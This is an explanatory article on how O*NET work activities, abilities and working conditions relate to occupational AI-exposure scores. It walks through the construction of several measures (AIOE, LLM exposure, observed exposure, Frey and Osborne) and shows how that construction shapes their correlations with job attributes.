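# How work activities and working conditions relate to an occupation's exposure to AI

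## What the job ratings and the exposure scores measure

An occupation's exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is a score for how much AI could perform or speed up the occupation's tasks, or how much people already use AI to do them. Economists, psychologists and AI companies have published several of these scores, mostly for the United States. Researchers compare the scores with descriptions of the jobs to see which kinds of work have high or low exposure. Roofers and bookkeepers, for example, differ in how much they use their hands, how much danger they face, how much text and arithmetic they handle, and how freely they choose what to do next. Any of these attributes may correlate with exposure across occupations.

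The descriptions nearly always come from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database that covers about 900 occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, and 16 of them used O*NET data. Most exposure scores therefore draw on the same database as the job ratings that researchers compare them with, so it helps to know who rated what and on which scale.

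### How O*NET describes a job

The smallest unit is the task statement, a sentence describing one thing that people in one occupation do. For example, cardiologists calculate the area of a heart valve from the speed of the blood. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) counts 18,796 such statements. Raters judge whether a task is relevant to the job, how important it is on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often it comes up on a seven-point scale from yearly or less to hourly or more. A task counts as core if at least 67% of raters judge it relevant and its average importance is at least 3.

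Task statements are too specific for comparing a cardiologist with a roofer, so O*NET groups them into three levels of work activities, with 2,087 detailed, 332 intermediate and 41 general activities. For example, the detailed activity "Study details of musical compositions" falls under the intermediate activity "Study details of artistic productions", which falls under the general activity "Getting Information". Most comparisons with exposure use the 41 general activities, which can be very broad. In a Pew Research Center study, *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, Kochhar (2023) points out that "performing for or working directly with the public" includes both dancing on a stage and answering customers' questions about a product.

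Every general activity has two ratings in each occupation, importance from 1 to 5 and level from 0 to 7. Level measures how demanding a form of the activity the job needs. An activity can have high importance and a low level, because a job can depend entirely on an activity but need only a simple version of it. For marine engineers, 18 experts gave Getting Information an average importance of 4.22 and an average level of 5.17. O*NET defines points on the level scale with examples. For the ability to understand speech, a 2 is enough to understand a television commercial, a 4 a coach's instructions and a 6 a lecture on advanced physics.

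Work contexts describe the conditions of the job, and their rating scales vary by item. Contact With Others runs from no contact (1) to constant contact (5). Face-to-Face Discussions with Individuals and Within Teams runs from never to every day. O*NET's *Work Context* file gives both the mean rating and the percentage of respondents who chose each answer, though most exposure research uses only the mean. The question on hazards is "How often does this job require exposure to hazardous conditions?", according to *Exposed to Hazardous Conditions*, a page on Singulariki, a third-party site that republishes the data. The average over 894 occupations is 2.02 out of 5. Most jobs seldom involve such conditions, and a small number of dangerous occupations account for much of the variation.

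Abilities and skills describe what a job requires of a worker. The 52 abilities are lasting capacities, such as manual dexterity or written expression. Skills are capacities that people develop. In May 2026, O*NET reorganised its 35 rated skills into 10 essential ones, such as reading comprehension, and 25 transferable ones, such as negotiation. O*NET rates abilities and skills on the same importance and level scales as work activities.

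Job holders, or occupational experts in their place, rate activities and contexts, while analysts rate abilities and skills, with eight analysts per occupation in the dictionary's examples. (Kochhar says O*NET's analysts rate activities, but the dictionary's entries list job holders and experts.) A panel of industrial psychologists drew up 381 links between abilities and work activities and 139 between abilities and work contexts, and the analysts draw on these links when they rate abilities. A dexterity rating is therefore an analyst's judgement, based partly on the job's activities and conditions, rather than a measurement of workers' dexterity. If dexterity and hazard ratings rise together, the rating procedure may be part of the reason.

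The job ratings are also subject to sampling error. O*NET's example for construction painters is based on 20 respondents. About 67% of them chose the middle of three answers about the length of their working week, but the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 18% to 95%, and O*NET recommends suppressing the figure. The mean is much more precise, at 1.99 with an interval from 1.52 to 2.47, which is a good reason for researchers to prefer it.

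The ratings also differ in age. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), release 31.0 of August 2026 updated the activity and context ratings for 177 of the 912 occupations with such survey data, and the other ratings date from earlier rounds. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate*, list these slow updates among the database's limitations and build an alternative from job advertisements. A later release will expand the work contexts from 57 items to 81, adding remote work, screen exposure and electronic monitoring. Until then, researchers studying whether screen time is related to AI exposure have to infer screen time from other items.

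### Where each attribute sits

The attributes that matter for exposure come from different parts of this structure, and some of them appear in more than one.

| Attribute | Part of O*NET | Items | Usual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | Ability | Manual dexterity | Analysts |
| Hazardous conditions | Work context | Exposed to Hazardous Conditions | Job holders or experts |
| Control of equipment | Work activity | Controlling machines; operating vehicles and equipment | Job holders or experts |
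| Control of equipment | Transferable skill | Operation and control of equipment | Analysts |
| Coordination with people | Work activity | Coordinating the work of others | Job holders or experts |
| Coordination with people | Transferable skill | Coordination | Analysts |
| Coordination with people | Work context | Coordinate or Lead Others in Accomplishing Work Activities | Job holders or experts |
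| Information handling | Work activity | Getting Information; Processing Information | Job holders or experts |
| Repetition | Work context | Time spent on repetitive motions; importance of repeating the same tasks | Job holders or experts |
| Freedom to decide | Work context | Freedom to Make Decisions; Determine Tasks, Priorities and Goals | Job holders or experts |

Coordination shows why the distinction matters. The skill of Coordination involves fitting in with the people around you, and the analysts gave it a middling importance of 2.75 for farm equipment mechanics. The activity and the context instead cover directing other people's work. A study that links "coordination" to low exposure may mean either, so the result needs to be reported with the item's full name.

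### What the exposure scores measure

LLM exposure, the score of Eloundou and colleagues, is based on judgements of whether a large language model (LLM), alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time each task takes. AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), by Felten, Raj and Seamans, instead links applications of AI, such as image recognition, to the abilities that an occupation needs. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) stresses that neither score measures whether anyone uses AI in the job.

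Observed exposure, a measure from the AI company Anthropic, counts tasks that a language model could feasibly do and that also appear in work conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Michael Webb's patent score measures how much the verb-noun pairs in AI patents overlap with those in descriptions of an occupation's tasks. It reflects what inventors have tried to patent, which may differ from what firms have installed.

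The best-known older score, by Frey and Osborne, predates current language models and gives the probability that computer-controlled equipment could take over an entire occupation. Robotics exposure scores measure how closely an occupation's work matches what robots can do or what engineers are building them to do. Kochhar explicitly excludes robots from his analysis, and a low score on a language-model measure is no evidence about an occupation's exposure to robots.

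### Exposure, automation, augmentation and job loss

Kochhar defines exposure as the likelihood that AI may replace or aid the activities that workers perform, and he declines to predict whether anyone will lose or gain a job. His definition covers both automation, in which AI carries out a task by itself, and augmentation, in which AI helps a person who stays in charge of the task. A chatbot that settles a customer's complaint automates the task, and software that suggests replies to a human agent augments it, yet both can give customer service the same exposure score. Putka and colleagues propose that O*NET publish separate indices for automation and augmentation. HumRRO, the research organisation where two of those three researchers work, adds that a focus on tasks leaves out parts of good performance such as helping colleagues.

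Even full automation of a task doesn't settle what happens to employment. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, illustrate this with an occupation that produces reports, Y, out of technology, A, and human work, H:

Y = [0.5·A^ρ + 0.5·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = −1 the inputs are complements, as with an analyst who needs software, and at ρ = 0.8 they are close substitutes. In both cases, 10 units of each input produce 10 reports. If an AI upgrade doubles the effective technology to 20, output rises to 13.3 reports with complements and 14.8 with substitutes. The difference is larger in the human work needed to produce the original 10 reports after the upgrade, which falls to about 6.7 units with complements and about 1.8 with substitutes.

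Whether an employer then cuts the hours or sells more reports depends on demand. If a lower price brings in enough new customers, employment can grow, a possibility economists call the Jevons paradox. An exposure score includes neither ρ nor the response of demand to price, so two occupations with equal exposure may fare differently.

### Correlation, by hand

A correlation measures the straight-line relation between two ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the occupations lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The example below uses illustrative numbers, not O*NET's, for five occupations, each with a rating for the importance of manual dexterity and an exposure score between 0 and 1. The average dexterity rating is 3.0 and the average exposure score is 0.40.

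| Occupation | Dexterity | Exposure | Dexterity minus average | Exposure minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 4.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Truck drivers | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Nurses | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.0 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Bookkeepers | 2.5 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Programmers | 2.0 | 0.60 | −1.0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The products in the last column add up to −0.80. They are negative because occupations above the average on one measure are below it on the other. The squared deviations add up to 2.5 for dexterity and 0.34 for exposure. Dividing −0.80 by the square root of 2.5 × 0.34, about 0.922, removes the units and gives −0.87. This is the Pearson correlation, which is what "correlation" means unless another type is specified.

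The rank correlation, or Spearman correlation, uses only the order of the occupations. From lowest to highest, the order for dexterity is programmers, bookkeepers, nurses, drivers and roofers, and the order for exposure is roofers, drivers, nurses, programmers and bookkeepers. The second order reverses the first except that programmers and bookkeepers are swapped, so the rank correlation is −0.90. If the bookkeepers' exposure rises from 0.80 to 1.00, the order and the rank correlation stay the same, but the Pearson correlation weakens to −0.78. A large gap between the two correlations may be due to a few extreme occupations or a curved relation. The gap is small for the two best-known exposure scores. Across 780 occupations, Yu finds a Pearson correlation of 0.833 between LLM exposure and AIOE, and a rank correlation of 0.853.

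Many studies report a standardised coefficient instead. In the example, one more point of dexterity goes with 0.32 less exposure (−0.80 divided by 2.5), which is hard to compare with results from scores on other scales. Observed exposure, for instance, has a mean of only 0.08 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 0.12, according to Steele and Cruz. Standardising converts each value into the number of standard deviations from the mean, so an occupation with an observed exposure of 0.20 scores 1. With only two variables, the standardised coefficient equals the Pearson correlation. Here it is −0.87, so one standard deviation more dexterity goes with 0.87 of a standard deviation less exposure.

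The two numbers differ once a researcher adds other variables. The coefficient then describes occupations that are alike in those other respects, and it can be much smaller. Yu relates LLM exposure to an index of 21 working conditions and obtains −0.674 across all occupations, but −0.350 within job families, the 22 broad groups of the US classification. Much of the first figure reflects differences between job families, such as construction and legal work. Weighting also affects the results. The five-occupation example counts roofers as heavily as nurses, although the United States has many more nurses. Yu reports results both with equal weights and with employment weights.

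None of this isolates the effect of any single attribute. Steele and Cruz cite work by Lambert and Schindler in which a job's suitability for remote work and its suitability for generative AI correlate at 0.7. Lambert and Schindler find that remote work explains the recent fall in entry-level employment better than AI does. Dexterity poses a similar problem, since occupations that need it also tend to differ from desk jobs in schooling, pay and place of work.

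A correlation across occupations also need not hold among the people within one occupation. O*NET publishes a single average for all nurses, and the exposure scores are averages of the same kind. Suppose that half of the nurses in the example do work with a dexterity rating of 2.5 and an exposure score of 0.20, and the other half do work with a rating of 3.5 and a score of 0.40. Among nurses, more dexterity then goes with more exposure. The averages for nursing are still 3.0 and 0.30, so the table does not change and the correlation across the five occupations is still −0.87.

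## How the construction of a measure sets the direction

Part of the association between a job attribute and an exposure score comes from how the score is calculated. If researchers calculate exposure from ratings of abilities that include manual dexterity, then dexterity and exposure will usually correlate regardless of what happens in workplaces. Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on how strongly the researchers linked dexterity to AI. Other scores start from tasks or records of chatbot use, and their creators' decisions about how to treat physical and in-person work have a similar effect.

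### AIOE: a weighted average of abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built AIOE in three steps. They chose ten applications of AI that were advancing quickly, including reading comprehension, translation, image recognition and abstract strategy games. They then surveyed 2,000 Americans on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, 200 per application, about whether the application was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. The answers give every ability one number for its link to AI. Finally, they averaged these numbers within each occupation, with more weight on the abilities that the occupation needs most:

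S = Σ(A·w) / Σw

Here A is an ability's link to AI and w is its weight in the job. The published scores are standardised, which changes the units but not the direction of any relationship, and they run from −2.67 to 1.53.

To see what dexterity does to the score, increase its weight slightly and leave the other weights alone. The numerator grows at the rate A and the denominator at the rate 1, so the quotient rule gives (A·Σw − Σ(A·w)) / (Σw)², which simplifies to:

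dS/dw = (A − S) / Σw

More dexterity therefore lowers a job's score if and only if dexterity's link to AI is below the job's current score, just as a new mark lowers a student's average only if it is below that average. The table applies the formula to two jobs, using illustrative numbers rather than those of Felten and colleagues.

| Ability | Link to AI (A) | Weight, bookkeeper | Weight, furniture mover |
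|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Trunk strength | 0.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Written comprehension | 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| Number facility | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| **Score (S)** | | **0.74** | **0.26** |

Dexterity's link of 0.3 is far below the bookkeeper's score of 0.74, so the derivative is −0.044, and raising dexterity's weight from 2 to 3 lowers the score to 0.70. The same link is slightly above the mover's score of 0.26, so the derivative is +0.004, and one more point of dexterity raises the score to 0.264. The sign can therefore reverse in the least exposed jobs, although the mover's rise is only about a tenth of the bookkeeper's fall.

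The derivative describes a change in one ability within one job while the others stay fixed, but a correlation compares jobs that differ in many abilities at once. If a second mover's job needed one more point of both dexterity and trunk strength than the first mover's, it would score 0.25 instead of 0.26. Across jobs like these, dexterity would correlate negatively with AIOE even though dexterity by itself raises the score. Including surgeons would make the correlation less negative, because their work combines dexterity with much reading and reasoning.

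The correlation of AIOE with each of the 52 abilities is therefore partly built in. Work activities and work contexts don't enter the formula, but O*NET's analysts consult them when they rate abilities, so some of their correlation with AIOE is built in indirectly. The links between AI applications and abilities are lay opinions about rather abstract pairs, such as language modelling and arm-hand steadiness. The International Labour Organization (ILO), in *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), warns that this kind of crowd-sourced mapping may oversimplify what jobs require.

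### LLM exposure: physical tasks count as zero

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored tasks instead of abilities. Their raters were people in one version and the language model GPT-4 in another. The raters put each task into one of three classes:

- **E0, no exposure:** a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a language model in a chat window would at least halve the time at equal quality.
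- **E2, exposure with software:** the model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. For each occupation, alpha is the share of tasks in E1, and gamma is the share in E1 or E2 (the 2023 version of the paper writes gamma as zeta). The usual score, beta, gives E2 tasks half weight because they need further investment in software:

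beta = alpha + ½(gamma − alpha)

If an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, with 2 in E1 and 8 in E2, its alpha is 0.10, its beta is 0.30 and its gamma is 0.50. The average beta across all occupations in the human ratings is also 0.30.

Physical tasks fall into E0 because a language model can't carry a tray or tighten a bolt, and so can't halve the time these tasks take. Beta is also a weighted average, of tasks that count 0, ½ or 1, so the derivative for AIOE applies here too. A task in E0 has a link of 0, which is the lowest score a job can have, so the furniture mover's reversal can't happen. Adding five physical tasks to the occupation above lowers its beta from 0.30 to 0.24, and adding them to any other job with some exposure would also lower its score.

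Besides the instructions given to raters, the designers' own labels influenced the measure. Eloundou and colleagues themselves labelled the activities that clearly required much physical effort or manual dexterity, and left the rest to hired annotators. The negative correlation between dexterity and LLM exposure in the human ratings therefore partly reflects the designers' judgement, which was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023. In the human ratings, occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship have an average beta of 0.04, against 0.42 for occupations that need no on-the-job training.

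In other places the method obscures the physical side of work, because the human raters mostly labelled O*NET's detailed activities without seeing the occupation. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques across a counter and an online merchant who emails a delivery confirmation. Task weights also affect measured exposure. When Eloundou and colleagues ignored how important each task is to a job, barbers came out with fairly high exposure. Some of their analyses count core tasks twice as heavily as the others, and some weight all tasks equally.

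An association between exposure and negotiation or caring is more likely to change with the rater than one between exposure and dexterity. GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same class for 65.6% of tasks, and their task-level beta scores had a correlation of 0.59. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that the raters often disagreed about meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and about decisions and counselling, where rules or norms call for human judgement or empathy.

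The half weight for E2 is also a choice. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) recalculates the score with other weights. The number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 is 5.5 million with no weight for E2, 36.2 million with half weight, and 74.1 million with full weight.

### Observed exposure: use that passes a feasibility test

Observed exposure starts from records of what people do with Claude, so it looks like an independent check on LLM exposure. It isn't fully independent, because Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings say that a language model could speed it up. The score of a task is:

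[at least 100 work-related uses] × [beta of at least 0.5] × a

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The factor a is 0.5 plus half the share of use in which Claude carries out the task by itself, so pure augmentation counts half as much as pure automation. Anthropic then averages the task scores over the occupation, weighted by an estimate of the time each task takes. These are illustrative cases:

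| Task | Uses | Rating | Automated share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to customers | 5,000 | E1 | 60% | 0.80 |
| Check invoices against internal records | 200 | E2 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Summarise case files | 60 | E1 | 50% | 0 |
| Repair a pump | 2,000 | E0 | 20% | 0 |

The last row shows how observed exposure depends on the earlier ratings. Even if mechanics asked Claude about pumps thousands of times, the task would still score zero because the earlier raters put it in E0. Any negative relationship between physical work and LLM exposure therefore carries over into observed exposure.

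The test removes little, because tasks rated E0 account for only 3% of the Claude use that Anthropic observed. Physical jobs would score low even without the test. The threshold of 100 uses has more effect. About 30% of US workers are in occupations with a score of exactly zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Observed exposure doesn't vary among these occupations, so within this group it can't correlate with dexterity or anything else.

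The feasibility test matters more when researchers use observed exposure to validate LLM exposure. Mouchel and colleagues calculated, for 3,391 tasks, how often a task with observed use has a higher LLM exposure score than a task without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The figure is 0.766 across all the tasks but 0.543 among the 1,863 that pass the feasibility test. Among those feasible tasks, LLM exposure predicts which ones people bring to Claude little better than guessing. It does separate tasks that a chatbot could help with from those it couldn't, but the test partly guarantees that separation. Yu rejects a similar hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption for the same reason.

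Steele and Cruz built a usage score without the feasibility test, using 1.9 million Claude queries from one week of August 2025 and published figures on ChatGPT. In the Claude half, they assume that AI could do 80% of the most queried tasks and 5% of tasks with no queries. They cut the figure to 40% for 223 tasks, mainly in teaching, counselling and scholarly writing, in which people mostly use Claude as a helper. This assumption lowers the exposure score of some work with people.

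In the ChatGPT half, each of O*NET's 41 general work activities gets a value between 5% and 30%, depending on its share of ChatGPT's use at work. Steele and Cruz average these values within each job, weighted by the activities' importance. This is the AIOE formula with activities in place of abilities, so the formula itself produces part of any correlation between their score and the importance of a general activity.

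### Scores that use job attributes as inputs

Frey and Osborne used job attributes more directly. They classified 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and trained a statistical model to reproduce the classification from nine O*NET variables. Three variables concern perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern social skill (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others). The model gives occupations with similar ratings on these variables similar probabilities of being automatable. Frey and Osborne applied it to 702 occupations and got probabilities from 0.003 to 0.99.

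They chose the nine variables as obstacles to automation, but the model didn't have to give each of them a negative sign. The signs come from the 70 occupations classified by hand. If these include assemblers, whom experts consider automatable, and surgeons, whom they consider safe, the model can learn that dexterity, which both jobs need, protects a job only in combination with something else. According to the ILO, the experts of the time assumed that most creative, social and non-routine mental tasks would stay out of AI's reach. A correlation between this score and negotiation, caring or dexterity partly reflects that assumption. Hazardous conditions are not among the nine variables, so their correlation with the score is less direct.

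The way Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) construct their machine-learning suitability score raises it for routine, rule-based work and lowers it for high-stakes work. Crowd workers rated 2,069 detailed work activities on 23 questions, such as whether a computer can read the inputs and outputs, whether the activity follows rules, whether data on it exist and how much is at stake. The score is the simple average of the 23 answers, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

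Scores vary little across occupations, with a standard deviation of only 0.11, so even one question out of 23 can matter. If the answers on stakes are one point less favourable for all of a job's activities, the job's score falls by 1/23, or 0.043. That is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average occupation well down the ranking.

Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), at the International Monetary Fund, adjust AIOE with O*NET's work contexts. They use the contexts to estimate how far AI would complement the people in a job, and they discount the exposure of jobs with high complementarity. In its simplest form, such a discount is:

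adjusted exposure = S × (1 − k·θ)

Here S is AIOE on a scale from 0 to 1, θ is an index of complementarity from 0 to 1, and k sets the strength of the discount. The formula and the numbers that follow are illustrative. With k = 0.5, a clerk with S = 0.80 and θ = 0.20 has an adjusted exposure of 0.72, while a judge with the same S and θ = 0.70 has an adjusted exposure of 0.52.

The discount can also reverse a correlation. A job with more freedom to decide than the clerk's might have a slightly higher S, 0.85, and a θ of 0.35. Its adjusted exposure is 0.85 × 0.825, or 0.70, which is below the clerk's 0.72. Freedom to decide then goes with higher AIOE but lower adjusted exposure, although nothing about the technology or the jobs has changed. If a context is part of θ, a finding that it "protects" against adjusted exposure is partly a result of the discount.

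### Raters who see the job's conditions

Some newer scores bring job conditions in through the rater. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi have language models rate every O*NET task again, this time with news articles and research abstracts about AI in the prompt. The models also see six O*NET ratings for the occupation:

- how often the job requires face-to-face discussions
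- how much responsibility it carries for other people's health and safety
- how automated it already is
- how important it is to be exact
- how important continuous, repetitive activities are
- how often it requires letters and memos

*Who Counts as Exposed?*, by the same authors, uses the same six ratings. Its prompt presents them as background that must not override the task itself, but also as a way to identify "potential substitution frictions". A model that follows the prompt will probably give lower exposure to jobs with a lot of face-to-face work or responsibility for safety. The rubric goes further and puts a task in E0 if more than half of the work is physical or depends on in-person interaction that software can't replace, so these tasks have low exposure almost by definition.

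To measure the effect of the additional context, Mouchel and colleagues ran seven models with and without it. The context consisted of the articles, the six ratings and a set of reasoning steps. With it, the average task score fell from 0.465 to 0.311. Among tasks that a separate Microsoft study classified as physical, the share with a score of 0.10 or less rose from 68.5% to 83.5%. But the context lowered the scores of most tasks, not just physical ones, and the probability that a non-physical task outscores a physical one fell from 0.915 to 0.885. The experiment added or removed all parts of the context together, so it can't show how much the O*NET ratings contributed.

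Choices about how to build a measure may matter most for manual jobs, where there is less evidence to go on. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* uses abstracts and articles, and the articles come largely from business and technology outlets. Only about 60% of occupations had a relevant article or abstract for at least one task, and coverage was thin in production and construction. A low score for roofers can therefore mean that journalists have written little about AI in roofing.

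Mouchel and colleagues still have a good reason to add context, which is that it makes the labels more consistent. Raising a model's temperature (the setting for randomness in its answers) from 0 to 1 changed the class of more than 20% of tasks without context, but fewer than 1.6% with it. Five people also compared the two labels for 200 tasks where the labels with and without context differed, and the majority preferred the label with context in 70.1% of cases. The five were authors or members of the research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately, so this is weak evidence that the labels are more accurate. The consistency doesn't show that they are accurate either, because a model that reads the same job conditions every time can make the same mistake every time.

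Agreement between models has the same limitation. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, point out that models and prompts can agree because they share errors. Three of the seven models in *Who Counts as Exposed?* are built on the Qwen family of models. The ILO suspects that models overrate their own abilities in general but underrate them on tasks that need embodied skill or tacit judgement. Underrating them on those tasks would exaggerate the negative correlation between dexterity and exposure. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) objects to all "blackbox" ratings, whether made by models or by people, because a reader can't see how the rater weighed the steps of a task. For example, a model can add up the prices in a restaurant order, but taking the order involves other steps.

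Calibrating the raters against real use adds another bias. Mouchel and colleagues also fitted a weighted average of their seven models to Anthropic's task scores, about 92% of which are zero. The fit gave 51% of the weight to the model with the lowest ratings, because low ratings are closest to zero. The best-paid fifth of workers has 2.8 times the average exposure of the worst-paid fifth under LLM exposure, and 4.9 times under the calibrated index with context. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version, which has a ratio of 3.9, for describing what AI can do rather than who uses Claude.

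### Where seven measures agree and disagree

Steele and Cruz compared their usage score with observed exposure, LLM exposure, AIOE, Webb's patent score, machine-learning suitability and Frey and Osborne's probabilities. (For LLM exposure they used a related measure, GPT-4's rating of how fully a model could automate each task, which has a task-level correlation of about 0.94 with beta.) The usage score and observed exposure have a correlation of 0.89, which is unsurprising because both rely on Claude data from 2025. LLM exposure and AIOE also agree well, which is more informative because LLM exposure comes from a language model's ratings of tasks and AIOE from crowd workers' opinions about abilities. The other three scores agree little with one another or with the newer scores.

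Even the agreement between LLM exposure and AIOE depends on whether other variables are included. Yu's correlation of 0.83 uses only the two scores. When Eloundou and colleagues put an earlier version of AIOE into a regression with seven other measures and wages, its coefficient was close to zero. That result is compatible with a high correlation between the two scores.

The disagreements are clearest when occupations are grouped by type. Steele and Cruz sorted them into the six interest types that career counsellors use: Realistic (physical and hands-on), Investigative (analytical), Artistic (creative), Social (helping and teaching), Enterprising (business and leadership), and Conventional (records and office systems).

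| Measure | Types with the highest exposure |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Realistic, Conventional |
| Machine-learning suitability | None; all are near the average |
| Webb's patent score | Realistic, Investigative |
| AIOE | Investigative, Enterprising |
| LLM exposure | Conventional, Enterprising, Artistic |
| Steele and Cruz's usage score | Social |

Hands-on work is among the most exposed types in two measures and among the least exposed in the newer ones, largely because of how the measures were built. Frey and Osborne asked about computer-controlled equipment, and the patent-based measure covers a good deal of hardware, whereas AIOE and LLM exposure mostly concern language and other software. Social jobs score highest on the usage measure because many people ask Claude for lesson plans and explanations. They do so even after Steele and Cruz reduce the score for tasks in which Claude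 mainly helps. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, treated social skill as an obstacle to automation.

The measures divide the same way on pay. In the ILO's comparison, the correlation between exposure and wages is −0.56 for Frey and Osborne, −0.07 for machine-learning suitability, 0.27 for Webb, 0.42 for LLM exposure and 0.54 for AIOE. Any attribute that is more common in low-paid jobs is therefore likely to correlate positively with exposure on some measures and negatively on others.

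Because the measures disagree, Steele and Cruz average them. Their preferred average leaves out Frey and Osborne's score, as well as observed exposure, which overlaps too much with their own measure. On this average, Conventional jobs have the highest exposure and Realistic jobs the lowest. Healthcare practice, which includes nurses, pharmacists and therapists, has the most occupations with above-median pay and below-median exposure. Management, finance, computing, engineering, law and education mostly combine high pay with high exposure. An average is useful to a student choosing a career but less useful for studying attributes, because a positive association in one measure and a negative one in another can cancel out, leaving a weak association that appears in neither measure.

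### One database behind most of the scores

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also combines measures. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), it sorts 831 occupations into four levels of exposure. It takes the median rank from three theoretical scores and the median rank from two usage scores, and then groups occupations that are similar on both. All five scores use O*NET:

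| Score | O*NET data | How physical work enters |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE | Abilities | Through the links between abilities and AI |
| LLM exposure | Tasks | Through the E0 class |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks | Through the same rubric, applied by GPT-3.5 |
| Observed exposure | Tasks | Through LLM exposure's feasibility test |
| Microsoft's Copilot score | Intermediate work activities | Through an AI's classification of tasks as physical or not |

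The five measures are therefore far from independent evidence on whether physical work has low exposure. Three of them use the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, and Microsoft's score has its own screen. Two of the three theoretical scores apply that rubric, so the median follows it when those two agree and AIOE differs.

When two measures share data, errors in that data can also create a correlation between them. Suppose O*NET's analysts rate a bookkeeper's dexterity one point too high. In the example above, AIOE would then be 0.04 too low. Across many occupations, such mistakes would produce a negative correlation between dexterity and AIOE even if the two were truly unrelated. LLM exposure is less vulnerable because its raters read task descriptions and never see the dexterity ratings. However, a task list that leaves out part of a job would still distort the LLM exposure score.

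Researchers can check the scores against data from outside O*NET. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) checks a set of exposure scores, most of which come from language models, against two other measures. The first summarises 232 O*NET attributes, including abilities, activities and contexts. It involves no language model, but it can't help show whether those same attributes go with exposure. The second is a 2024 survey that asked workers in 333 occupations whether they used AI at work. The survey suits that question much better because the answers don't depend on anyone's rating of the job.

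O*NET also describes American jobs, and most scores assign a task the same exposure in every country. Garg and colleagues had a language model rate 18,797 tasks separately for 124 economies, for automation of all kinds, not only AI. In the typical high-income country, the ranking of occupations correlates at 0.95 with the American ranking. In the typical low-income country, the correlation is 0.76, partly because firms there often lack the machinery, digital records and connected systems that automation needs. These ratings also come from a language model, but they improved predictions of firms' reported AI use in 19 of 23 European countries held out of the fitting. An association between a job attribute and exposure in the United States may therefore carry over well to Germany but less well to a country where clerks work on paper.

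## Information, writing and computer work

The work activities associated with higher exposure are mostly ones in which people take in and produce text, as chatbots do. These include getting, interpreting and documenting information, writing, working with computers, analysing and advising. In 2023 researchers could only predict this pattern. Kochhar sorted O*NET's 41 general activities by judgement for the Pew study, and Eloundou and colleagues relied on raters. Researchers have since matched large samples of conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to O*NET's tasks and activities, and workers have graded AI answers to tasks from their own occupations.

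### What people ask chatbots to do

Chatterji, Deming and colleagues used GPT-5 to match ChatGPT messages to O*NET's 332 intermediate activities, then grouped these into the 41 general ones (*How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). About 27% of messages concerned work. Deming's *ChatGPT really does offer mundane…* (2025) reports that five general activities account for nearly half of the work messages: documenting and recording information, making decisions and solving problems, thinking creatively, working with computers, and interpreting information for others. No activity outside the top ten accounts for more than 1%.

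Steele and Cruz use the same study and report even more concentrated use, with 14.0% of queries for each of the top four activities and 8.4% for each of the next four. Deming's figures are probably more reliable, because Steele and Cruz's add up to more than 100%. This may be partly because they filled in values for four missing activities from similar ones. Either way, the 18 least common activities each account for 0.2% of use or less.

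Writing makes up about 40% of work messages, and technical help, which includes programming, about 10%. Across all ChatGPT use, over half of the writing requests ask the model to edit, criticise or translate text that the user supplies rather than draft new text. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people also use ChatGPT to summarise documents or to cut 1,000 words to 800.

Private use differs from use at work. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports shares of 19.3% for getting information, 13.1% for interpreting it and 12.8% for documenting it, which appear to cover all messages. Getting information ranks first there but isn't among the top five activities at work. A measure that mixes work and private use will therefore overstate how much AI helps people look things up in their jobs.

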